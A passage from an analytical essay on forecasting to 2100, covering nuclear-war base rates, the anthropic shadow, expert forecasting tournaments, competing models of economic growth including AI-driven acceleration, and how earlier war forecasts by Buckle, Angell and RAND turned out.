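| Low values much more likely, with an average of 0.1% | 0.09% | 6% |
| Half the weight on exactly 0.01%, the other half on Laplace's assumption | 0.02% | 1.3% |

The last row is so low because Laplace's assumption fits the record very badly. It gives 80 years without nuclear war a probability of only 1 in 81, while a yearly risk of 0.01% makes them almost certain. Someone who starts evenly divided between the two therefore ends up 99% sure of the lower risk. That confidence is unjustified, because the comparison is between a very safe world and one that is probably very dangerous, and it leaves out the moderately dangerous worlds in between. Applying Laplace's rule to 960 months instead of 80 years gives almost the same chance for the next 73 years.

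Near misses can add information. Suppose there have been ten crises since 1945 in which nuclear war was a serious possibility, and such crises continue at the same rate. The probability of nuclear war over the next 73 years is then about 17% if each crisis has a 2% chance of ending in one, and about 60% if each has a 10% chance. Even at 10%, there was about a one-in-three chance that all ten crises would end without nuclear war, so the record doesn't rule out the higher figure. To choose between the two, a forecaster needs evidence about what happened inside each crisis, such as how much control leaders had over their forces and how close anyone came to giving an order.

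### Does survival hide the danger?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the past look safer than it was. It calls the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow".

Their example is a supervolcano. Suppose a huge eruption has a probability *P* of 50% in a given period, and humanity has a probability *Q* of 10% of surviving one. Among 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 do, and people survive on 50 of them. Survivors on 550 planets now look back, and 50 of them, or 9%, find an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. In general, this ratio is

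(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*.

As *Q* approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the past can't be used to estimate the probability of an event that would certainly wipe out humanity. They thought the bias affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, at least when those estimates rely on traces found on Earth.

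Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors can take the record at face value. He agrees that if the true probability is 50%, survivors will typically find eruptions in only 9% of past periods. But this does not mean that survivors who find eruptions in 9% of periods should believe the true probability is 50%, because a planet that dangerous would almost certainly have no survivors.

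Suppose survivors look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, a rate of 9%. They want to know whether *P*, the true probability of an eruption in each period, is 50% or 9% (1 in 11). Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if *P* is 9%. Given that they survived, finding two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if *P* is 50%, and this smaller effect produces the anthropic shadow. Together, the evidence favours 9% by about 5,000 to one. The survivors would get exactly the same ratio if they ignored their survival and treated the eruptions as coin tosses. Once they know the number of eruptions, the chance that all of them were survivable depends only on *Q*, so it is no further evidence about *P*.

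Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, whereas an Earthling could not. But if they know the same facts about Earth's history, he sees no reason for their estimates to differ. The estimates should depend on the evidence they have, and it is irrelevant that the Earthling could not have had different evidence.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how people should reason about their own place among all possible observers. In replies to Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about the paper, a commenter named Trammell gives the example of someone who thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After surviving one year, they should lower the probability they give the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, showed that under one theory of such reasoning,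 the existence of a second planet would make the figure 38.5%. Both doubt that this small difference supports the original argument. Trammell adds that a past frequency of zero always underestimates the chance of an event that can happen, whether that event is extinction or rain in a place where nobody has yet seen any.

Thomas's argument seems right, but the dispute makes little difference to forecasts of war, because even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening in a given period, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it did, the original formula would correct the estimate by only 11%.

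Our species' long survival is good evidence about natural dangers. Thomas discusses a study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that uses the roughly 200,000 years of human history. Humans would be about a million times as likely to survive that long with a yearly natural extinction risk of one in 100 million as with a risk of one in 14,000. But nuclear weapons have existed for fewer than 100 of those years, so survival before 1945 is no evidence that people can live safely with them.

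### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters often start with a base rate, then adjust it for what is different about the present. The base rate for a world war or something comparable varies widely depending on which past cases they count.

| Reference class | Yearly rate | Chance from 2027 to 2099 |
|---|---|---|
| World wars, 1901–1945 | 4.4% | 96% |
| General wars over five centuries (Braumoeller) | 2% | 77% |
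| World wars over the past two centuries | 1% | 52% |
| Wars at least as deadly as the Second World War (Clauset) | 0.56% | 34% |
| The same, if large wars stay as rare as in 1940–2003 | 0.33% | 21% |

The rows differ partly because they count different things. A general war between today's great powers might end quickly and kill far fewer than 16 million soldiers. The second and third rows are therefore more useful for judging whether the great powers will fight, and the fourth and fifth for judging the risk of mass deaths. The first row is the easiest to reject, because its 45-year period was chosen for containing two world wars.

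No rule determines the best reference class. A narrow one, such as relations between nuclear powers, resembles the present more closely but contains no world wars. A broad one contains several, but they involved monarchs who fought over dynastic claims with muskets. Forecasters usually consult several classes and give the most weight to those that resemble the present in the features they believe cause war. The resulting estimate looks like a simple count of past wars, but it also depends on the forecasters' beliefs about causes.

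Any adjustment for present circumstances needs an end date. Suppose a forecaster starts with a risk of 0.5% a year, which gives a 31% chance over 73 years, and thinks that rivalry between the United States and China doubles the annual risk. The chance over the whole period rises to 37% if the rivalry lasts twenty years and to 52% if it lasts until 2100. Great-power rivalries have rarely kept the same form for seventy years, so a forecast for the whole century should change less in response to current events than a forecast for the next decade.

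Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who starts with the low rate of large wars since 1940 and then lowers it because of nuclear deterrence has probably done so, since deterrence may be one reason the rate was low. The same applies to someone who starts with the rate from 1914 to 1945 and then raises it because of the danger of nationalism.

### The persuasion tournament

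In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people who combine this kind of evidence professionally would reach similar answers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament the institute ran between June and October with 169 forecasters. They were either experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI), or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in short-range forecasting contests.

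Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. Outcomes in 2100 would be known too late to award prizes, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

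The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, several times the share that died in the Second World War. The final medians for events by 2100 were as follows.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
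| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The nuclear figures are close to an estimate based on past wars. Clauset's formula gives about a 4% chance of a war that kills 10% of humanity in battle between 2027 and 2099. Moving the exponent by one standard error gives a range of 2% to 9%, which includes both medians. The agreement is partly accidental, because the formula covers only battle deaths and has no five-year limit. Still, the disagreement between the groups about nuclear war is no larger than the uncertainty in the historical data.

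*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported large disagreements between the groups, with the widest gap on AI, and very little convergence over the months of the tournament. The lack of convergence is surprising if we expect reasonable people with the same information to move closer to agreement when they argue.

One likely reason is that they started from different assumptions, which the available evidence couldn't correct. Someone who thinks new technologies are usually less dangerous than people fear will demand strong evidence for a 10% risk, while someone who thinks AI has no useful precedent will give little weight to the record of past technologies. Each can understand the other's argument and remain unpersuaded. The way people joined the tournament may also have contributed, because some experts work on catastrophic risks because they already thought them likely,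 while superforecasters earned their title on questions where expecting little change is usually correct.

### Did the more accurate forecasters see less risk?

The forecasters' short-range accuracy does not settle their disagreement about the long run. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that accuracy had no detectable relationship with beliefs about risks by 2100. The least accurate quarter of participants did not hold systematically different views about extinction from the most accurate.

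Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but it does not directly show how dangerous AI is and has little bearing on nuclear war.

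Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen. A formula that always predicts no world war would have been right in every year since 1945, but it would have given no warning in 1913 or 1938. Beating forecasters on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a formula can predict rare catastrophes. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to prefer the group medians.

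More questions will be settled in 2030, but those about catastrophes will mostly be settled because no catastrophe has happened. Twenty years without a nuclear catastrophe are almost certain whether the chance of one by 2100 is 4% or 8%, so such a period would favour the lower figure by only about 1.01 to one.

### What would narrow the range

The standard error of Clauset's exponent is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of wars used to estimate it, so halving it would require four times as many wars. Researchers now have 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At the historical rate, another 153 or so would take more than five hundred years to accumulate. Adding past wars that existing lists omit, as Project Mars does, would reduce the error sooner.

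Better data on the course of each war could help most in estimating the chance that a conflict grows. Clauset and colleagues want figures for individual battles, and they suggest that wars between states may escalate too fast for yearly totals to capture. Weekly or monthly deaths from the world wars and the wars of the nineteenth century would provide hundreds of observations on large wars between states, compared with 97 yearly observations in the present study. Researchers could check directly whether such wars really have no tendency to calm down, and measure whether alliances, territorial disputes or foreign aid make a sudden jump more likely.

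For nuclear war, the most useful evidence would be about the steps that lead to it: how often crises occur, how often they bring nuclear forces to high alert, and how reliably leaders and warning systems have prevented a launch. Governments still keep much of this secret. A forecaster who learned that several past crises had come closer to war than historians believed would have reason to raise the estimate without waiting to see whether a war occurred.

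Future tournaments could ask participants which events in the next few years would change their minds, and by how much. Two people who put the risk of nuclear catastrophe at 4% and 8% might disagree about whether a direct clash between American and Chinese forces would stay limited, or about how many countries will have nuclear weapons by 2035, which can be checked within a decade. If they make the same predictions about everything that can be observed before 2100, their disagreement comes from their starting assumptions, and more tournaments will not resolve it.

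## Whether economic growth can be extrapolated

Forecasters have far more data on prosperity than on world wars. Average income in the leading economies has risen in most years for two centuries. Economists who have studied these figures disagree about whether growth will continue at its present pace, slow almost to a halt, or speed up enormously, so the past trend may not be a safe guide to income in 2100.

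### Two centuries of growth after millennia of stagnation

For most of history, income per person hardly grew. Estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, used in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), put average world income at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 prices. That is a rise of 21% in fifteen centuries. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, which is fast enough to rise 21% in about eleven years. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, income per person rose ninefold between 1900 and 2017, or about 1.9% a year, according to *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019).

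The early figures are partly guesswork. Roodman uses error margins of 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700 and 75% for the year 1, and he assumes that people in 10,000 BC lived at subsistence, on $400 a year. Still, the long stagnation is hardly in doubt. If income had grown by even 0.1% a year between the years 1 and 1500, it would have been only about $126 in the year 1, far too little to live on.

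### Growth that speeds up

Total output has a different history from income per person, because population was growing too. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. Roodman's model captures this acceleration with a rule whose core is

growth rate of output = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is world output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, growth is constant. If *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Using data since 10,000 BC, and allowing for decay and random shocks, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55.

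At that value, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before (2^−0.55). After a doubling that took 19 years, the next would take 13 years, then nine, then six. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047, because his fitted model implies faster growth than the world has recently had.

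The equation relies on the fact that everybody can use the same idea at once. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output, so also doubling the stock of ideas more than doubles it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, explains in a plainer account of his research that better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep mostly led to larger populations, and more people then had more ideas.

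Roodman does not expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could collapse as well as take off. In one of his simulations, output soars, then falls to zero as growth uses up natural resources.

Recent growth counts against the model. Under this rule, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of *B* and the number of years left before output becomes infinite. A path ending in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026, but the world economy has grown by only about 3% a year since 2019. Roodman found that growth has fallen further and further short of the model's predictions since 1960. Extending his data from 2000 to 2019 also moved the median predicted date from 2031 to 2047.

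A likely reason is that higher output no longer leads to faster population growth. As people grew richer they had fewer children, and American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population is about eight billion, and its growth is slowing.

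### A sequence of faster modes

The economist Robin Hanson breaks the same history into separate periods of steady growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes three of them, which correspond to hunting, farming and industry. In the simplest version, world output is the sum

*Y* = *a*₁ × 2^(*t*/*T*₁) + *a*₂ × 2^(*t*/*T*₂) + …,

where *t* is time, each *a* is the starting size of a mode, and each *T* is the time it takes to double. The fast modes are present from the beginning but are at first too small to notice.

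Suppose an economy has a farming sector of size 1,000 that doubles every thousand years and an industrial sector of size 1 that doubles every twenty. After a century, industry makes up 3% of output, and the whole economy is growing by less than 0.2% a year. Two centuries later, industry makes up 96%, and growth is above 3%. An economist who extrapolated from the first century would have greatly underestimated later growth.

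According to Roodman, Hanson suggested, based on the pattern of past growth modes, that the next one would double output in a matter of days. Growth within a mode is steady until the next mode becomes large enough to matter, so two centuries of steady growth are no evidence against this projection. But it rests on only two past transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and two cases cannot establish how much faster growth would be after a third.

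### Growth that slows down

Other economists expect growth to fade. Robert Gordon argues that inventions such as electricity, running water and the car changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Charles Jones's explanation is that new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. A simple version of his equation is

growth rate of productivity = *c* × *R*/*A*^*β*,

where *A* is productivity, *R* is research effort, *c* is a constant, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. To keep growth constant, research effort must grow *β* times as fast as productivity. Roodman cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues that *β* was about 3.1 in the United States between 1930 and 2015. Productivity growth of 1% a year would then require research effort to grow by 3.1% a year.

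Research effort cannot keep growing indefinitely if the population stops growing, because eventually there would be nobody left to recruit. If research effort stopped growing when productivity growth was *g*, productivity growth after *t* years would be *g*/(1 + *βgt*). If it stopped today, with productivity growing at 1%, that rate would fall to 0.3% by 2100.

A third group thinks economists should extrapolate the amount by which productivity rises each year, instead of the percentage. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that this amount stays about the same, so the percentage shrinks, although the amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, and reported that professional productivity forecasts fit it better than constant percentage growth.

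The table applies these rules to a quantity that stands at 100 in 2026 and is growing by 2% a year. Economists developed the rules for slightly different quantities, such as productivity and world output, so the table compares only the shapes of the paths.

| Rule | Level in 2100 | Growth rate in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find, and research effort stops growing (*β* = 3.1) | 174 | 0.4% |
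| The same amount is added every year | 248 | 0.8% |
| The same percentage is added every year | 433 | 2% |
| Growth rises with size (*B* = 0.55) | About 2,000 | About 10% |

Hanson's model would follow the third row until a new mode took over.

Most people have the third row in mind when they extrapolate growth, but it is the hardest to justify in theory. In Roodman's equation, growth stays constant only if *B* is exactly zero. Growth eventually explodes if *B* is positive and fades if it is negative. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) similarly criticises the usual theories for requiring innovations to spill over to other producers to a very precise degree, which detailed evidence does not support.

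However, for a forecast to 2100, *B* only has to be close to zero. If it were 0.05, growth of 2% today would reach just 2.2% by 2100. American experience suggests that *B* has been small for a leading economy. Income per person in the United States has risen about 29-fold since 1820. If *B* had been 0.55, growth would now be more than six times as fast as in 1820, yet it has averaged about 1.7% throughout. Constant growth therefore describes the last two centuries in the United States well, although nobody has convincingly explained why it should last.

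### Artificial intelligence in growth forecasts

AI could restore the link that broke when people began having fewer children. If machines can do research, an economy can turn its output into more researchers by building more computers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth then accelerates much as in Roodman's equation. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

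Most economists expect something in between. In a survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Two other forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists surveyed gave an average probability of 14% to AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, with a typical range from 1% to 7%, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3%.

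The 14% may be too low, since forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. But even assuming very rapid progress raised economists' median growth forecast by only one percentage point. The survey found that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Economists who expected modest effects often noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Those delays are a reasonable base rate for a tool that people must learn to use, but a weaker one for a technology that can itself do research.

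### Why a fast decade says little about the next

Extrapolation works much worse for single countries than for the leading economies as a group. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Pritchett and Summers compared countries' growth in each decade since 1950 with their growth in the next. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.36, so growth in one decade accounted for only 6% to 13% of the variation in the following one. Countries that had grown unusually fast or slowly tended to move back towards the average, a pattern called regression to the mean.

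In most of their estimates, about a fifth to a third of a country's lead in growth rate carries over into the next decade. A country that grew five percentage points faster than average in one decade would typically grow only one to one and a half points faster in the next. Large countries were no more consistent than small ones. Booms lasted longer than slumps on average, but even the higher figure for booms implied that more than half the lead would disappear.

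Pritchett and Summers used a regression to forecast growth in China, where income per person had grown by 9.7% a year between 2000 and 2010. If that rate had continued, China's economy would have grown from $9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. The regression instead predicted growth of 3.9% a year and an economy of about $20 trillion. They thought even 7% growth would be unusual, about two standard errors above the prediction. A version of the model that covers ten years at a time predicted 5% a year for roughly the decade to 2023. According to official figures, China's income per person grew by between 5% and 6% a year in that decade.

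The low persistence of growth rates is also evidence about what causes growth. A country's climate and culture change slowly, and its institutions usually do too, so if they determined growth, the same countries should have grown fast in every decade. Pritchett and Summers conclude that such features affect how rich a country is more than how fast it grows.

Extrapolation is sometimes strikingly accurate. Extending Denmark's 1890–1916 growth rate over the next 94 years predicts its 2010 income to within about 1%. But Denmark had been growing at 1.9% a year, close to the long-run average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave nearly the same forecast. Such successes are also easier to find among countries that are rich today, since they are rich partly because their growth continued. The same method would have failed for Argentina, which in 1890 was about as rich as France or Germany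 and much richer than Sweden.

Forecasters can use regression to the mean to predict that a country with exceptional growth will probably become more ordinary, but not to predict the average growth rate itself, which was close to zero before 1800.

### Why long-range intervals are wide

Müller and colleagues tried to forecast the average and individual countries together. Their data cover 113 countries with 97% of the world's population. In the model, the logarithm of a country's income per person is

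*y* = *f* + *c*,

where *f* is a path of growth common to all countries and *c* is the country's distance from it. Countries move back towards the common path, but extremely slowly. A rich country's distance from it typically takes more than 300 years to lose half its correlation with its starting value.

The central forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next hundred years, with a 67% chance that the rate will be between 1.1% and 3.0%. Income per person would roughly triple at the low end of that range and grow about twentyfold at the high end. For the United States, the 67% range is 0.7% to 2.6%.

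More than a century of data cannot narrow the interval much. A century-long forecast depends on whether the underlying growth rate drifts over several decades, and the data contain few chances to observe that. Most yearly changes are irrelevant because recessions and recoveries largely cancel out. When the researchers removed fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, a country's 118 yearly figures shrank to 17 numbers. The data contained almost no information about how much the common growth rate drifts, so the width of the interval depends partly on the researchers' initial assumptions about that drift.

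An error of one percentage point in the yearly growth rate changes projected income after a hundred years by a factor of about 2.7. The interval for average growth is narrower over a hundred years than over fifty, because good and bad decades have longer to offset each other, but the gap in projected income still widens. For a typical country, income at the top of the interval is about four times income at the bottom after fifty years, and about nine times after a hundred.

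Müller and colleagues also tested how the model would have performed in the past. When they fitted it only to data up to 1977, its forecasts of how countries would fare relative to the common path were too optimistic. About half the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of the predicted range. Forecasts starting in 1987 and 1997 were much better.

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) surveyed experts and found a similar range. Their median forecast was that world income per person would grow by 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a two in three chance that growth will be between 1.0% and 3.2%, and about a 3% chance that people will be poorer in 2100 than they were in 2010. The paper also compared the survey with a statistical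 forecast, and both showed more uncertainty than most climate models had assumed, according to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth and its potential climate effects*. The agreement is reassuring, but the experts had learned from the same history that the statistical method uses.

Even forecasts for the United States alone leave much room for disagreement. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a median forecast of 1.5% annual growth in total output, with a 68% interval from 0.7% to 2.3%. The 2.5% that economists gave Karger and colleagues lies just above that interval.

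### Rare economic disasters

Bell curves can understate the risk of the worst outcomes. Suppose an economy has grown by 2% a year on average for several decades, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If growth followed a bell curve, the chance of a 10% fall in any one year would be about one in a billion. But many countries have suffered falls that large.

*Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870* (NBER, 2008), by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa, collects cases of economic crisis, defined as a fall of at least 10% in a country's output or consumption per person over a short period. It estimates the probability of a crisis at about 3.5% a year. The average fall was 22% and lasted three and a half years. Output per person fell by 29% in the United States between 1929 and 1933, and by 41% in France after 1939.

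If the rate of 3.5% a year still holds, a typical country has about a 93% chance of at least one such disaster between 2027 and 2099. The United States has not had one since 1950. At the historical rate, a country would have about a 7% chance of going that long without one. As with the long peace, the odds may have fallen or the country may have been lucky.

A 3.5% yearly chance of a disaster that causes a 22% loss also lowers average growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year if the losses are permanent. Someone who measured a country's growth only in decades without disasters could overestimate its long-run rate by that much. The true figure is probably smaller, because economies partly recover. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, estimates that an average disaster cuts consumption by about 30% over six years,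 and that roughly half of this is later reversed. That would shrink the effect on growth to about 0.4 percentage points a year.

Many of these disasters happened together, during the world wars and the Great Depression, so the average of 3.5% a year combines long periods in which few countries were in trouble with short ones in which many were. A forecast of world income therefore depends partly on a forecast of war, and has the same uncertainty about the largest wars.

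Some of the worst years are missing from the data. Müller and colleagues have figures for China from 1929 to 1938 and again from 1950, but none for most of its war with Japan or for the civil war that followed. They treat missing years as missing at random. The model still captures the overall change in income between 1938 and 1950, but not how far income fell in between.

### How prosperity differs from war

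Economic growth is still safer to extrapolate than peace. One war can kill more people than all the other wars on a list combined, but no recorded economic disaster has come close to erasing two centuries of growth. If the United States lost 41% of its income, as France did, Americans would still be about 17 times as rich as in 1820.

Growth also leaves behind knowledge, which usually survives the destruction of factories and cities. Roodman fitted his model to estimates spanning a million years and found that the world's productive capacity decayed by only about 0.004% a year. He considers this far too slow for buildings or machines, but plausible if most of what matters in the long run is ideas. Peace does not accumulate from year to year as knowledge does. But accumulated knowledge does not guarantee rising income. People knew far more in 1500 than in the year 1 but were only slightly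 richer, because the population had grown too.

The records of 113 countries over 118 years also contain less independent evidence than they appear to, because countries trade with one another, copy the same technologies and suffer the same world wars. In Müller and colleagues' model, the average correlation between two countries' growth over fifty years is 0.59. If every pair had that correlation, 113 countries would provide about as much information about average growth as two independent ones.

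There are even fewer cases of changes in the growth process itself. The world has had one industrial revolution, and the base rate for another such change depends on the choice of reference class, as it does for world wars. Counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions gives two changes in about 10,000 years, which implies a chance of about 1.5% of another between 2027 and 2099. Using Philippon's three steps since 1650 raises the chance to about 44%, though for much smaller changes. Neither estimate accounts for ways in which AI might differ from earlier technologies.

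Forecasting that people will be richer in 2100 than today is much safer than forecasting how much richer. The spread that Christensen and colleagues found implies about a 97% chance that people will be richer, leaving catastrophes aside. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and experts put it at 20%. If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of leaving average income below today's level, the probability that people will be richer would fall to about 93% using the superforecasters' estimate, or 88% using the experts'. In both cases, catastrophe would account for most of the risk that people will not be richer.

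## How earlier forecasts from trends turned out

Growth forecasts can be checked within a decade or two. Forecasts about war take longer to check, but people have been making them since at least the 1850s, and enough time has now passed to check many of them.

### Buckle and the forty years' peace

In 1855, during the Crimean War, the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle described war as "steadily declining" in a passage later published in the first volume of his *History of Civilization in England* (1857). His evidence was the falling number of wars in Europe, and above all the nearly forty years of peace after Waterloo, which he thought no leading country had ever matched.

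Buckle attributed the decline to the growth of knowledge, which he thought had strengthened the classes that lived by peaceful work and drawn talented men away from the army. He denied that moral feeling was the cause, because moralists had learned nothing new about the evils of war for centuries. He blamed the Crimean War on a quarrel between "the two most barbarous monarchies now remaining in Europe", Russia and Turkey.

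Buckle gave no date or probability, but his theory implied that the best-educated nations should fight least. According to Smith, in *Among My Favorites*, Buckle still expected progress to continue indefinitely when he died in 1862. Within nine years Prussia, which had some of the best schools and universities in Europe, had fought Denmark, Austria and France. In 1914 the most educated countries in the world went to war with one another. Buckle's observation that Britain and France, old enemies, had become allies in the Crimea has held up better. They have not fought each other since, apart from British clashes with Vichy forces in the Second World War.

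Gat also treats Russia as an exception, but with better justification than Buckle. He had set Russia apart by 2019, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, whereas Buckle made his exception after the Crimean War had started.

### What Angell claimed

Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that a modern state could not profit from conquering another, because wealth now depended on credit, which conquest would destroy. In a passage that The Spectator (1933) quoted, he predicted that if Germany invaded London, there would be a run on every bank in England and chaos nearly as bad in Germany, whose bankers had credit in London. A German general who looted the Bank of England would find that his own balance in Berlin had vanished. But Angell did not predict peace. War on the Rocks quotes his sentence "War is not impossible" to correct the common belief that he said it was.

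Angell's claim that war would not pay held up well, since even the victors of 1918 were left with enormous debts. His financial prediction did worse. The Spectator recalled that bank balances did not disappear when war came, "or not then", and that Britain seemed as prosperous as ever during four years of fighting. He had underestimated how much governments could do to keep banks and factories running.

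No war could refute Angell's main thesis, that war is futile, because each new war could count as another illustration of it. In the preface to the fourth American edition of *The Great Illusion*, he said he had added an appendix on the First Balkan War to show his principles at work. The thesis supports a forecast of peace only if one also assumes that governments will recognise the futility of war in time.

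Economics Observatory's *Can researchers predict conflicts and their consequences?* reports that bond markets showed no sign that investors expected the First World War until more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The economist John Maynard Keynes had invested on the assumption that there would be no war.

### Optimism after the Cold War

In 2002 researchers in Uppsala and Oslo published a list of 225 armed conflicts since 1946, which showed that the number of conflicts fell steeply after the Cold War. *The Peace That Never Came*, a blog about conflict data, says that leading scholars and people at the United Nations then became cautiously optimistic. In 2005 the *Human Security Report*, directed by Andrew Mack, said the number of conflicts had fallen by more than 40% since the early 1990s.

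The trend claim was accurate. A forecast made in 2005 that conflicts would stay rarer than in the early 1990s would have been right for about ten years and wrong after that. There were still only 33 conflicts involving states in 2013, but there were 61 by 2024. Most of the optimists did not say how long they expected the improvement to last, so their forecasts cannot be scored.

### RAND's projection to 2040

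Watts, Frederick and colleagues made much more specific forecasts in *A More Peaceful World?* (2017). They built their projections at RAND for the US Army, which wanted to know what kinds of war to plan for over the next 25 years. They first estimated how roughly a dozen factors, including trade, economic growth, territorial claims and shifts in power between rivals, had affected the chance of conflict. For this they used wars between states from 1900 to 2007 and civil conflicts from 1964 to 2009. They then took projections of most of these factors from a forecasting tool at the University of Denver, worked out each country's chance of civil conflict in each future year, and added up the chances, so that four countries with a 25% chance each count as one expected conflict. They did the same with pairs of countries for wars between states.

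Civil conflict had been rising for several years when they wrote. They judged that the rise was likely to be "relatively short-lived", although it could easily last several more years, and unlikely to be a "new normal" lasting decades. In their central projection, civil conflict declined gradually until 2040, with large falls in most of sub-Saharan Africa, and wars between states stayed rare, with a possible small rise after 2020 as power shifted in East Asia. They also considered four pessimistic scenarios, including a global depression and an aggressive China. Only one of these brought violence close to the worst levels of the past century.

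At first the death toll seemed to support the forecasts. In *Organized violence, 1989–2019*, Pettersson and Öberg (2020) counted almost 75,600 deaths in 2019 from conflicts involving states, fighting between other armed groups, and deliberate attacks on civilians. This was the lowest total since the Syrian civil war began. The table continues the series with figures for 2022 and 2023 from *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* by Davies, Engström and colleagues, for 2024 from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), and for 2025 from Uppsala University.

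| Year | Conflicts involving states | Deaths in organised violence | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 54 | 75,600 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 55 | 310,000 | 3.9 |
| 2023 | 59 | 154,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 61 | 188,000 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 65 | 244,600 | 3.0 |

The wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine caused most of the deaths in the 2022 peak, which later revisions have raised to about 317,000 deaths, according to Poleg in *Deaths in Organized Violence*. The number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. Thirteen conflicts in 2025 each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most such conflicts since 1992. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, calculates that conflicts involving states killed more people in battle in the past five years than in the previous twenty. Even so, war still kills a much smaller share of humanity than it did before 1945.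 The world wars each averaged more than 100 battle deaths per 100,000 people a year.

The projections for civil conflict counted countries, so it is fairer to judge them by that count than by deaths. The number of countries with a conflict involving a state was 38 in 2022 and 35 in 2025, which is too small a drop to mark the start of a decline. Africa, where Watts and colleagues expected some of the largest improvements, had more such conflicts in 2025 than any other region. They did better on war between states, since they named Eurasia as one of the two regions of most concern. They may still be right that the rise in conflict will not last for decades, but it has already lasted about twelve years.

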